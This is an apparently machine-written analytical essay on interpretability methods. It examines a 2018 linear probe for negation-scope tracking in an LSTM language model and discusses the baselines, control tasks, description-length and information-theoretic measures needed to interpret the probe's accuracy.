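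For example, suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1, with equal values inside a scope and different values outside it. No flat boundary separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones, so both the linear probe and the output layer would fail to distinguish them. At the next word, the gates could make the distinction linear by having one unit copy the second value only if the first was +1, and another copy it with the sign reversed only if the first was −1. Their sum would be positive inside the scope and negative outside it. A later prediction could therefore depend on information that a linear probe could not detect one word earlier.

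Recurrent networks sometimes learn non-linear codes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols, then looked for a separate set of directions in the hidden state for each position in the sequence. They tested these directions by swapping their contents between two sequences and checking whether the output changed to match. The swap always worked in networks with 1,024 units and practically never in those with 48 or 64, although even the smallest networks repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly. The small networks had stored the symbols at different magnitudes instead of in different directions. When Csordás and colleagues took the magnitudes into account, they successfully replaced symbols in 83 to 87 per cent of cases.

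The Gulordava network has 650 units in each layer, but it has to store much more than nine symbols, so its size does not show which kind of code it uses. A high score from a linear probe shows that information is available to the output layer, but the information may still be present when the score is low.

### The scope experiment

Jumelet and Hupkes ran labelled sentences through the Gulordava network and saved the hidden states of the final layer. They started every sentence from the same initial state, the average of the network's final states over all the sentences in their corpus. From 32,000 sentences they obtained 250,000 pairs of a state and a label, and they used 90 per cent of the pairs to train the probe and the rest to test it.

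That is fewer than eight pairs per sentence, but the sentences in a later part of the experiment average almost 16 words. Jumelet and Hupkes presumably used only some of the words, but they do not explain how they chose them or whether they split the training and test data by sentence or by word. Splitting by word would put states from the same sentence in both sets. This probably made little difference, since a probe with 3,255 parameters cannot memorize much of 225,000 training examples.

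For comparison, Jumelet and Hupkes trained a second probe on word vectors from GloVe, a method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur near. The vectors had 300 numbers each and, like the network, were trained on English Wikipedia. They combined the vectors with what they call an additive model, presumably by adding up the vectors of all the words so far. In the heading of their results, however, they call the vectors averages. A sum tends to grow with every word and can therefore reveal the position in the sentence, which an average hides. Both methods discard the order of the words.

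The probe on the LSTM's hidden states assigned the correct label to 89.7 per cent of the test data, compared with 72.5 per cent for the probe on GloVe vectors. In a separate evaluation on 3,000 complete sentences, the LSTM probe labelled every word correctly in 56.8 per cent and the GloVe probe in 22.1 per cent.

One of the sentences that the LSTM probe labelled perfectly begins "I'd never seen anything like it and it". The probe changed from label 3 to label 5 at "and", although no comma marks the end of the scope. Jumelet and Hupkes picked this sentence as a remarkable example, so it shows that the probe can find an unmarked boundary but not how often it does.

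They also published a confusion matrix for each probe, which counts how often the probe mistook each label for each of the others. Below, the columns show the correct labels and the rows show the labels the probe assigned. The percentages in the last row follow from the counts.

Probe on the LSTM's hidden states:

| Assigned label | 1 (before) | 2 (licensor) | 3 (inside) | 4 (NPI) | 5 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
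| 1 | 14,891 | 83 | 408 | 2 | 760 |
| 2 | 203 | 2,870 | 42 | 0 | 59 |
| 3 | 850 | 42 | 14,555 | 15 | 1,286 |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 32 | 3,005 | 44 |
| 5 | 520 | 11 | 821 | 0 | 6,507 |
| Total | 16,477 | 3,007 | 15,858 | 3,022 | 8,656 |
| Correct | 90.4% | 95.4% | 91.8% | 99.4% | 75.2% |

Probe on the GloVe vectors:

| Assigned label | 1 (before) | 2 (licensor) | 3 (inside) | 4 (NPI) | 5 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
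| 1 | 11,166 | 87 | 1,077 | 0 | 249 |
| 2 | 178 | 1,847 | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4,708 | 1,072 | 14,166 | 353 | 4,003 |
| 4 | 17 | 0 | 84 | 2,669 | 36 |
| 5 | 408 | 1 | 449 | 0 | 4,368 |
| Total | 16,477 | 3,007 | 15,858 | 3,022 | 8,656 |
| Correct | 67.8% | 61.4% | 89.3% | 88.3% | 50.5% |

Inside the scope, the two probes are almost equally accurate, at 92 and 89 per cent. The GloVe probe gets its high score by overusing label 3, which it assigns to 52 per cent of all words when only 34 per cent should have it. A sum of word vectors still includes "n't" after the scope has ended, and the GloVe probe places 46 per cent of the words after the scope inside it, compared with 15 per cent for the LSTM probe.

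Some of the GloVe results are harder to explain. The probe places 4,708 words inside the scope before the licensor appears, which a program that only checked for "not" would rarely do. This suggests that the baseline is weak. But the probe is surprisingly good at identifying the NPI, given that a running sum also contains the vector for "any" at every later word.

The high scores for labels 2 and 4 on the LSTM's states are the least interesting part of the result. The data contain only four licensors and seven NPIs, so the probe can do well on these labels mostly by recognizing the word the network has just read.

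### Words after the scope

The LSTM probe is weakest on label 5, which marks words that come after the scope. These make up 18 per cent of the words but account for 41 per cent of the errors. The probe places 1,286 of them inside the scope and 760 before the licensor.

The 760 errors don't matter for licensing, because an NPI is equally unacceptable in both places. They may arise because a new clause, such as "but he died peacefully", looks much like the start of a sentence. If labels 1 and 5 were merged, accuracy on the words after the scope would rise from 75 to 84 per cent, and overall accuracy on the 3,000 sentences from 89.0 to 91.7 per cent.

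Jumelet and Hupkes report that the probe correctly labelled 90.3 per cent of the first words after the scope. They attribute the lower overall score for label 5 mostly to longer sentences in which the probe mislabelled many of the words after the scope. The counts support this. If nearly all of the 3,000 sentences have at least one word after the scope, about 2,700 of the 6,507 correct answers are for first words. That leaves about 3,800 correct answers for some 5,700 later words, an accuracy of roughly two-thirds.

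The errors are also concentrated in certain sentences. If they were spread evenly, 89 per cent accuracy per word would leave only about 16 per cent of sentences of average length free of errors, but the actual figure is 56.8 per cent. Sentences with errors contain four on average.

A network with a simple on-off signal for scope should not show this pattern, because the signal should stay off once the scope ends, making later words as easy to label as the first word after it. But that first word is often a comma or the final full stop, so the 90.3 per cent may partly reflect how easy punctuation is to recognize. Jumelet and Hupkes do not give separate figures for scopes that end without punctuation.

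Some of the errors may be due to the labels. A comma can be ambiguous until the next word arrives, and the parser may have extended some scopes too far. Sentences with two negations are another likely source. In "He didn't say anything, but he wasn't happy", the word "happy" is inside the scope of the second "n't", but it gets label 5 because the labels follow the licensor of "anything". A probe that correctly placed "happy" inside a scope would be marked wrong. Other negations can also come before the labelled licensor. The probe classified 203 words before the labelled licensor and 59 words after the scope as licensors, and some of these were probably other negations.

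### From accuracy to tracking

Jumelet and Hupkes write in their abstract that the model "appears to be aware of the scope". According to Alishahi and colleagues, when a probe predicts a property accurately, researchers usually infer that the network's representations encode that property. The claim that the network tracks scope, meaning that it stores information about scope and uses that information, requires five premises.

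1. The labels are right. A probe that reproduces the parser's mistakes gets credit for them.

2. The score is higher than trivial means can achieve. Jumelet and Hupkes made one such comparison, with GloVe. They did not test an LSTM with random weights, which can be a demanding baseline. Alishahi and colleagues describe experiments by Zhang and Bowman in which probes predicted parts of speech quite accurately from the states of untrained LSTMs, because those states still reflected the identity of nearby words.

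3. The probe responds to scope and not to something that usually accompanies it. A hidden state that registered only "a few words after 'not'" or "a clause has just ended" would often lead to the right label. In the arithmetic experiments, Hupkes and colleagues compared two strategies that made different predictions, but the scope experiment has no such rival hypothesis. Kletz and colleagues later designed a less direct test. They trained classifiers to predict whether a hidden word was an NPI or a PPI from the vector of a randomly chosen position in the sentence. If a model represents licensing scope, the prediction should be better from positions inside the scope.

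4. The network carries the information forward. What reaches the later words could be a fading memory of "not" itself instead of a signal that starts at the licensor, persists through the scope and stops at its end. The probe examines each state separately and cannot tell the two apart.

5. The network uses the information to predict words. The linearity argument establishes only that the output layer could use it. Belinkov considers this gap a main limitation of probing, because the probe's accuracy is measured without reference to the network's own predictions. In the same paper, Jumelet and Hupkes found that the network usually gives NPIs a higher probability when the licensor is present, but they did not test whether this depends on the information that the probe had found.

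If the first three premises hold, scope is readable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden states better than suitable baselines can. Calling it tracked requires the fourth premise, and calling it used requires the fifth. Hupkes similarly wrote in 2020 that even with a very simple probe it can be difficult to establish a causal link between the extracted information and the model's behaviour, and recommended experiments that intervene in the network.

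## What a probe's accuracy has to beat

On the test data, the probe on the LSTM's hidden states scored 17 points higher than the probe on GloVe vectors. This gap is not strong evidence, because GloVe is a weak baseline. A simple rule that ignores syntax also does better.

### A rule with one bit of memory

The rule works as follows:

- Give every word label 1 until "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody" appears.
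- Give that word label 2.
- From then on, give "any" and its six related words label 4 and every other word label 3, right up to the end of the sentence.

Jumelet and Hupkes did not test this rule, but its score follows from the totals in their confusion matrices. The rule never assigns label 5, so it gets all 8,656 words after the scope wrong. If it gets everything else right, its accuracy on the 47,020 words is

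$$
\frac{47{,}020 - 8{,}656}{47{,}020} = 81.6\%.
$$

On the same words, the LSTM probe scores 89.0 per cent and the GloVe probe 72.8 per cent. The LSTM's lead over the best baseline falls from 16 points to 7.

The rule depends only on the current word and whether a licensor has appeared yet. An LSTM could record whether one has appeared in a single unit that switches on at "n't" and never switches off. A linear probe on this network's hidden states could score nearly 82 per cent, even though the network would not represent where the scope ends.

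This figure is slightly too high for the rule, because it is based on the assumptions that the first licensor in a sentence is always the labelled one and that every "any" word before the end of the scope has label 4. The first assumption fails in sentences with an earlier negation. Even if all 203 words that the LSTM probe took for licensors before the labelled one were earlier negations, and each made the rule mislabel six words, the rule would still score 79 per cent. It would take more than 4,100 extra errors to bring the rule's score down to GloVe's level.

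The rule makes no attempt at the hardest part of the task, which is to decide whether a word is inside the scope or after it. The 3,000 sentences contain 24,514 words with label 3 or 5, and answering "inside" every time is right for 64.7 per cent of them. The confusion matrices give the corresponding scores for the two probes:

| | All five labels | Words inside or after the scope |
|---|---|---|
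| Rule that never ends the scope | 81.6% | 64.7% |
| Probe on GloVe vectors | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Probe on the LSTM's states | 89.0% | 85.9% |

Here GloVe beats the rule, even though it ignores word order. Its accuracy is about halfway between that of the constant answer and that of the LSTM. The hidden states seem to contain information about where scopes end that a sum of word vectors lacks, but the margin is 10 points, and some of it may not come from syntax. Punctuation alone is a strong clue. If the last token of every sentence is outside the scope, a rule that gave that token label 5 would score 88 per cent overall.

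Probing studies now commonly compare probes with classifiers that use surface features. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a linear probe chose among ten emotions with 63.6 per cent accuracy, while a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6 per cent. A classifier that used only weighted word counts scored 54.6 per cent, nine points below the linear probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with classifiers based on words, word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier one can build from surface features. For scope, the one-bit rule is a first attempt at such a classifier and almost certainly not the strongest.

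No one appears to have rerun the 2018 scope probe with a baseline of this kind, or with the other controls researchers have proposed. The closest later experiment is in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), which probed translation models for negation scope in English. A probe with one hidden layer of 512 units reached an F1 score of 74.72, clearly below two systems designed to detect scope. The experiment included no comparison with an untrained network or random labels, so it is unclear how much of that score came from what the translation model had learned.

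### An untrained network

An LSTM with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its hidden states still depend on the words it has processed. A probe can learn to use this information, so the probe's accuracy on an untrained network shows how much the architecture and the probe can achieve without any training of the network.

A probe can be accurate even when the network it reads is untrained. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the states of several LSTMs. Accuracy was 96.9 per cent with a pair of language models trained on 63 million sentences, one reading forwards and one backwards, and 93.8 per cent with an LSTM whose weights were random. Choosing each word's most frequent tag gave 89.9 per cent, so even the random network's states contained useful information about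 context.

When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1 per cent, its accuracy was still 94.8 per cent on the trained network but dropped to 74.5 per cent on the untrained one, below the 81.8 per cent for choosing the most frequent tag. They suspected that a probe with plenty of data identifies the neighbouring words from an untrained network's states and memorizes which tags go with which combinations. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single hidden state. Probes did better at this on the untrained network than on any trained network, although they did worse on it at parts of speech.

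This matters for scope because the one-bit rule depends only on recognizing words. A probe on an untrained network would succeed in applying the rule if the trace of "n't" lasted long enough. In an LSTM, small random weights and zero biases put every gate close to one half, so the memory cell keeps about half of its content at each step. The scopes in the 3,000 sentences average about six words, and after six words less than 2 per cent of the trace would remain, mixed with traces of the later words. The probe would probably do well on licensors, NPIs and the first few words of the scope, and worse on the rest of the scope.

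The useful comparison is therefore between trained and untrained networks late in the scope and just after it. A large gap there would mean training had taught the network to preserve the signal through the scope or to drop it afterwards. If there were no gap, the 89 per cent would be evidence about LSTMs in general, not about what this one had learned from Wikipedia. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing only the recurrent layers would separate what the layers learned from what the vectors already contained.

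One random network could be unusually good or bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using many and turning the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. For a probe, the procedure is to randomize the network $B$ times, train a new probe each time, and compare the resulting accuracies $T_1, \dots, T_B$ with the accuracy $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network:

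$$
\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}
$$

If the trained network beats all of 100 random ones, $\hat{p}$ is 1/101, or just under 0.01. The test would take little compute for scope, since a random network needs no training and the probe is a small logistic regression. A low $\hat{p}$ would not mean the margin was large, so the accuracies would still matter.

### Random labels

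A probe may be powerful enough to learn almost any labelling, whatever the hidden states are like. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task with arbitrary answers. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in all sentences. "Cat" might always be a verb and "ran" always a preposition. Nothing in grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define the probe's selectivity as

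$$
\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.
$$

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" reports results for probes on ELMo, a model consisting of LSTMs that read a sentence in both directions. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on tags assigned to each word at random, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorizing words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

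Selectivity can also distinguish networks on which a probe is about equally accurate. The linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the ELMo layer and 20.6 on the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the ELMo layer relied less on word identity and more on something ELMo had learned in training.

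Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a check on probes in their 2026 survey, but the original control task, which gives each word a fixed random label, fits scope badly because a word like "books" can come before, inside or after a scope. The control task would test how easily the probe can identify the current word. That matters for labels 2 and 4, which together cover only eleven words, but has little bearing on the choice between labels 3 and 5.

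A control for scope should instead preserve the suspected shortcut and randomize everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a design that would transfer. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the average advantage was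 about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

For scope, one could shuffle labels 3 and 5 among all the words at a given distance from the licensor, say six positions after it. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only how often scopes have ended by that point. Any gain in accuracy from training on the real labels would show that the hidden states distinguish words inside the scope from words outside it at the same distance.

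Low selectivity can result from the hidden states as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe scored 74.48 per cent on random parts of speech, although another test had suggested it was highly selective, and questions whether such a score depends on the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's results support this doubt. Their linear probe's score on the control task, found by subtracting selectivity from accuracy, is 75.7 per cent on the untrained LSTM, 71.2 on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 on its second. The probe was the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from how easily it can identify the current word from each set of states.

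### Smaller probes and less data

A more direct way to prevent memorization is to limit the probe. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer of their non-linear probe from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on real parts of speech fell only from 97.3 to 97.2 per cent, while its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Training the probe on fewer sentences also helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help.

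The scope probe is already small, with five labels and 3,255 weights, compared with 45 tags and about 46,000 weights for Hewitt and Liang's linear probe. Reducing its training data to 1 per cent would still be worthwhile, because that reduction exposed the difference between trained and untrained networks in Zhang and Bowman's experiment. It would leave 2,250 examples, fewer than the probe has weights.

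Limiting a probe's capacity can rule out the explanation that it memorized the labels, but not that it found a shortcut. The one-bit rule is easier to learn than scope, so a probe with very few weights and very little data might learn it first.

### Counting the bits

Choosing how far to shrink a probe, or how much data to withhold, is somewhat arbitrary. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that takes both into account. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the states predict the labels well, the labels take very few bits to send. But Bob also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits to send.

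One of their two methods avoids sending the probe. Alice sends the first small block of labels without any compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's probabilities to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. For $n$ labels of $K$ kinds, with blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length in bits is

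$$
L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)},
$$

where $q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_{j-1}$ examples gives to the correct label. A label to which the probe gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label of which it is certain costs nothing. The total is low if the probe is accurate and becomes accurate early.

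Voita and Titov applied this measure to Hewitt and Liang's two tasks. On ELMo's word vectors, before any LSTM layer, the description lengths were 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, because the probe needed far more data to memorize the random tags. Accuracy gave the opposite ranking, at 96.3 per cent on the random tags and 93.7 on the real ones. On the first LSTM layer, the description lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. Description length also barely changed with the probe's size or random starting point, whereas changing these sometimes reversed the accuracy ranking of two layers.

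Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones. In the task most similar to scope, the probe had to name the type of a phrase, such as a noun phrase. It scored 86.4 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 77.6 per cent on a version with random weights above the word vectors. Describing the labels took 570 kilobits with the trained states and 1,081 kilobits, nearly twice as many, with the untrained ones.

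If the five scope labels were equally likely, identifying each word's label would take $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. The labels' actual frequencies reduce this to 2.02 bits. If the one-bit rule works as assumed, it leaves uncertainty only between labels 3 and 5, which averages 0.49 bits per word. About three-quarters of the information in the scope labels therefore has nothing to do with where the scope ends.

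The LSTM probe's answers leave more uncertainty than the rule's, because the probe's mistakes involve all five labels and the rule's involve only one. Given only the label that the probe chose for a word, about 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the correct label remain on average. Using the probabilities that the probe assigned to the labels would lower this figure, but Jumelet and Hupkes did not publish them. The comparison also favors the rule by assuming that it never misidentifies a licensor. Still, it shows that a probe with higher accuracy than a trivial rule does not necessarily extract more information.

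A short description length would not prove that the hidden states encode scope, since simple shortcut rules also have short descriptions. A better test would measure how many fewer bits it takes to encode the scope labels given both a rule's output and the hidden states than given the rule's output alone.

### The sentence already contains the answer

All these controls assume that a hidden state can contain more or less information about scope. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that, taken literally, this is a mistake. They measure what a representation $R$ reveals about a label $T$ by their mutual information,

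$$
I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),
$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label at the start and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that no computation on a piece of data can increase its information about something else. An LSTM computes its hidden state from the words so far, so for the scope label $y_t$

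$$
I(y_t; h_t) \le I(y_t; x_1, \dots, x_t).
$$

The hidden state cannot contain more information about scope than the words do. If different sequences of words always produce different vectors, the words can in principle be recovered from the vector, so it contains exactly as much information about scope as they do. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT, but with exact arithmetic it should also hold for almost any LSTM, including one with random weights. An ideal probe would then be equally accurate on a trained and an untrained network. Its accuracy would measure how predictable scope is from the preceding words of an English sentence, not what either network had learned.

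Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer, so they prefer the most accurate probe to the simplest. They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table, so maximizing selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. Memorization is legitimate in the scope probe too, since the probe can only connect "never" with label 2 by memorizing the pairing.

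They propose comparing the representation with a simplified version of itself, such as one that retains only the identity of the current word, instead of using random labels. The gain is the extra information in the full representation. In experiments on eleven languages, BERT's gain over fixed word vectors was at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty about grammatical relations between words. For parts of speech, the gain was positive in only five languages. The same approach would suit scope, with the output of the one-bit rule as the simplified representation. The gain could then be at most 0.49 bits per word.

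For six languages, the estimated gain on parts of speech was negative, which is impossible according to the theory. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes had to learn from limited data and could not extract everything that BERT's vectors contained. The best reply to their argument is that information that is present but hard to extract is of little use to a network whose next step is a fixed, simple computation. The Gulordava network's output layer can only take weighted sums, so it cannot reconstruct the sentence from the hidden state and parse it. If training has arranged the states so that a weighted sum separates words inside a scope from words after it, it has made the information easier to use, even though it has added none.

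Pimentel and colleagues accept that measuring ease of extraction is a sensible goal for probing, but point out that "ease" needs a precise definition and that counting a probe's layers does not provide one. Description length is one candidate, because it accounts for the effort of learning as well as for errors. Two networks whose states contain the same information about scope can have very different description lengths.

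The 89 per cent accuracy is evidence that a linear classifier can extract most of the labels from the hidden states, and the comparison with GloVe suggests that this is harder with word vectors alone. We can't yet tell whether training made the labels easier to extract, because that requires a comparison with an untrained network.

### Words from the same sentence

A test score can also be too high because the test data resemble the training data too closely. Jumelet and Hupkes do not say whether they kept the words of each sentence together when they split their data. If they did not, practically every test word had other words from its own sentence in the training data. Neighbouring hidden states share much of their content, and neighbouring words usually have the same label. A probe could then label a test word correctly because its hidden state resembles those of training words from the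 same sentence.

The published scores show no sign that the probes depended on familiar sentences. If they had, both should have done worse on new ones. On the separate evaluation of 3,000 sentences, the LSTM probe's accuracy was 0.7 points lower than on the test data, and the GloVe probe's was 0.3 points higher. However, Jumelet and Hupkes do not say whether the 3,000 sentences were new. If they overlapped with the training data, both of the LSTM probe's scores could be too high, though the probe is probably too small to have gained much from the overlap.

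Leakage would be a greater danger in the control experiments. A probe with a large hidden layer can memorize more, and an untrained network's states make it easier to recognize individual words. A careless split could therefore make the untrained baseline look better than it is and hide a real effect of training. Assigning whole sentences to either training or testing would prevent this. Testing on data from a separate source is safer still. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trains its probes on 450 prompts from one collection and tests them on 2,474 from others.

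The same study estimates its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole prompts. For scope, the natural unit to resample is the sentence, because the LSTM probe makes about four errors in each sentence where it makes any. Resampling sentences instead of words widens the uncertainty around the probe's 89.0 per cent accuracy, but probably by less than one point in either direction. The probe's seven-point lead over the one-bit rule is therefore too large to be due to sampling chance.

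## Telling scope apart from distance and clause boundaries

The LSTM probe's lead over a simple rule shows that the hidden states contain some information that helps predict where scopes end, but that information may not be about scope itself. Words in the scope of "not" are usually also near "not", in the same clause and before the next comma. A network that tracked only one of these properties would still give a probe a good basis for choosing between labels 3 and 5.

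### Where the scope ends in the published examples

Jumelet and Hupkes print three sentences that their probe labelled perfectly. These are the relevant parts, with the scope in brackets:

- I'd never [seen anything like it] and it ...
- I don't [think I'm going to come to you for reassurance anymore],
- I'm not [taking any more risks than we have to],

A rule that ends the scope at the next punctuation mark correctly labels the sentences with "reassurance" and "risks". In the sentence with "never", the next punctuation mark is the ellipsis, so the rule wrongly includes "and it" in the scope. If the rule also stops at "and", it labels all three sentences correctly.

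Distance does worse, because the scopes are 4, 11 and 8 tokens long and no fixed length fits more than one of them. Whether clause boundaries work depends on what counts as a clause. "I'm going to come to you" is a clause inside the scope of "n't", so a probe that detected the end of the smallest clause would mark the scope as ending too early, after "think". If a clause includes the smaller clauses that depend on its verb, but not those joined to it by "and", its end matches the end of the scope in all three sentences.

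### How far punctuation goes

Research on automatic scope detection, in which researchers train networks directly on scopes that people have marked, gives an idea of how much a system can achieve with punctuation alone. *Detecting negation scope is easy, except when it isn't* (Fancellu, Lopez and colleagues, 2017) compared a bidirectional LSTM with three lines of Python code that start at the negation word and mark everything up to the nearest punctuation mark or the edge of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of scopes that each system marked exactly right, using the better of two versions of the network for most of the corpora.

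| Corpus | Punctuation rule | LSTM | Training scopes that punctuation delimits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reports | 94.7% | 94.2% | 93% |
| Product reviews | 77.9% | 78.1% | 80% |
| Medical abstracts | 64.6% | 81.4% | 64% |
| Sherlock Holmes stories | 26.2% | 68.9% | 40% |

On clinical reports and product reviews, the network was no better than the rule. Fancellu and colleagues then separated the scopes delimited by punctuation from the rest. Across all their corpora, the network marked 85 per cent of the punctuation-delimited scopes exactly right and 40 per cent of the others. For product reviews, the figures were 92 and 23 per cent.

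The rule does badly on the Holmes stories partly because the scopes marked there include the subject, and there is usually no punctuation between the subject and the negated verb. When Fancellu and colleagues re-marked 100 sentences from the product reviews in the same way, punctuation delimited only 42 per cent of the scopes. Jumelet and Hupkes label the licensing scope, which leaves out the subject. In this respect their labels resemble the original ones in the product reviews, where the rule does well.

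The rule is less useful for some kinds of text. On the customer service conversations in *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019), the rule had an F1 score of 0.66 on words inside the scope, compared with 0.88 for an LSTM.

A network can also learn to find boundaries that punctuation does not mark. Khandelwal and Sawant (2019), in *NegBERT*, trained BERT to mark scopes. On medical abstracts, it marked 95.8 per cent of scopes exactly right when there was punctuation at a boundary and 95.0 per cent when there was not. On product reviews, the figures were 90.8 and 54.9 per cent. They attribute the drop to a shortage of training examples without punctuation, but by their own counts the reviews contained about 640 such sentences and the abstracts about 680. Something else about the reviews, perhaps less consistent scope annotation, must account for much of the difference.

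The published scores of the 2018 probe do not separate scopes whose end is marked by punctuation from those whose end is not, so its average could likewise be high even if it performs poorly on the unmarked ones.

### Distance and the trace of "not"

A probe can use distance only if the hidden states encode how long ago the network read "not". An LSTM can learn to count. Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, trained one to read 300 words and then output the middle one. A linear model could use the memory cell to predict how many words the network had read, with an $R^2$ of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. The values of two units rose steadily until the middle word and then fell to almost zero.

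That network had to count to do its task. A language model has less reason to count, but it may encode distance without a counter. If its gates let the trace of "not" fade gradually, the strength of the trace indicates how far back "not" occurred. The trace may also outlast the clause, since *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that an LSTM language model used about 200 words of context on average.

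*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a single direction in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, that approximately separates a phrase from the same phrase with "not" before it. The paper measures this signal at the phrase's last token. Showing that the signal follows scope would also require measuring it after the scope ends and finding that it had dropped by more than the extra distance explains.

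Nearby words also predict NPIs fairly well. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 12,000 pairs of sentences in 33 languages, each pair contrasting an acceptable and an unacceptable use of an NPI or a similar item. A model based on sequences of up to five words preferred the acceptable sentence in about two-thirds of the pairs. All the neural models became less accurate as the distance between licensor and NPI grew, although the effect was weaker in larger models. Evidence that a model tracks scope, whether from a probe or from the model's predictions, therefore has to go beyond what distance alone can explain.

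### Asking one word about another

Jumelet and Hupkes used their probe to predict which zone a word was in. To control for distance, Kletz and colleagues instead gave a classifier the vector of one word and had it predict information about a different word in the same sentence. They trained the classifier without scope labels and used the four zones only afterwards, to test whether the vectors of words inside a scope gave more accurate predictions than those of words outside it at the same distance from "not".

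Klafka and Ettinger had used this approach in *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) to test, for example, how much the vector for "questioned" reveals about "lawyer" in "The lawyer questioned the judge". Kletz and colleagues applied it to the base and large versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a later model with the same design. All four models learn to fill in missing words from the context on both sides.

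In one experiment, the classifier had to decide whether the sentence contained "not" or "n't". Kletz and colleagues took 40,000 sentences with exactly one of these and 40,000 with neither, and picked a random token from each. They excluded the negation and any auxiliary that can contract with it, such as "did", because these would have made the answer too obvious. The classifiers had two 450-unit hidden layers, which made them much more powerful than a linear probe. Their power matters less here than it did in 2018, because the goal is to compare zones and the same classifier handles all of them.

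Kletz and colleagues then applied the classifiers to their sentences with "not" and an NPI, and compared tokens at the same position relative to "not". For instance, five tokens after "not", some scopes have ended and others are still open. They did this at eight positions before "not" and six after it, and averaged the 14 differences. The difference at each position was statistically significant.

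The other experiment tested licensing more directly. Kletz and colleagues hid an "any" or "some" word from the model, and the classifier had to predict from another token's vector which kind of word was hidden. They then repeated the comparison between zones.

| | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a "not"? Accuracy | 74.3% | 73.1% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
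| Advantage inside the scope | 3.0 points | 3.5 points | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| "Any" or "some"? Accuracy | 64.2% | 63.7% | 56.6% | 68.6% |
| Advantage inside the scope | 7.4 points | 3.1 points | 1.4 points | 8.7 points |

The accuracies are for mixed test sentences, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. The "any" or "some" task is harder because many of the tokens are irrelevant to the answer and both words are often possible. RoBERTa-base scores barely above chance, which may be why its advantage is so small. Size does not explain the differences, since the advantage is bigger in the larger version of RoBERTa but smaller in the larger version of BERT.

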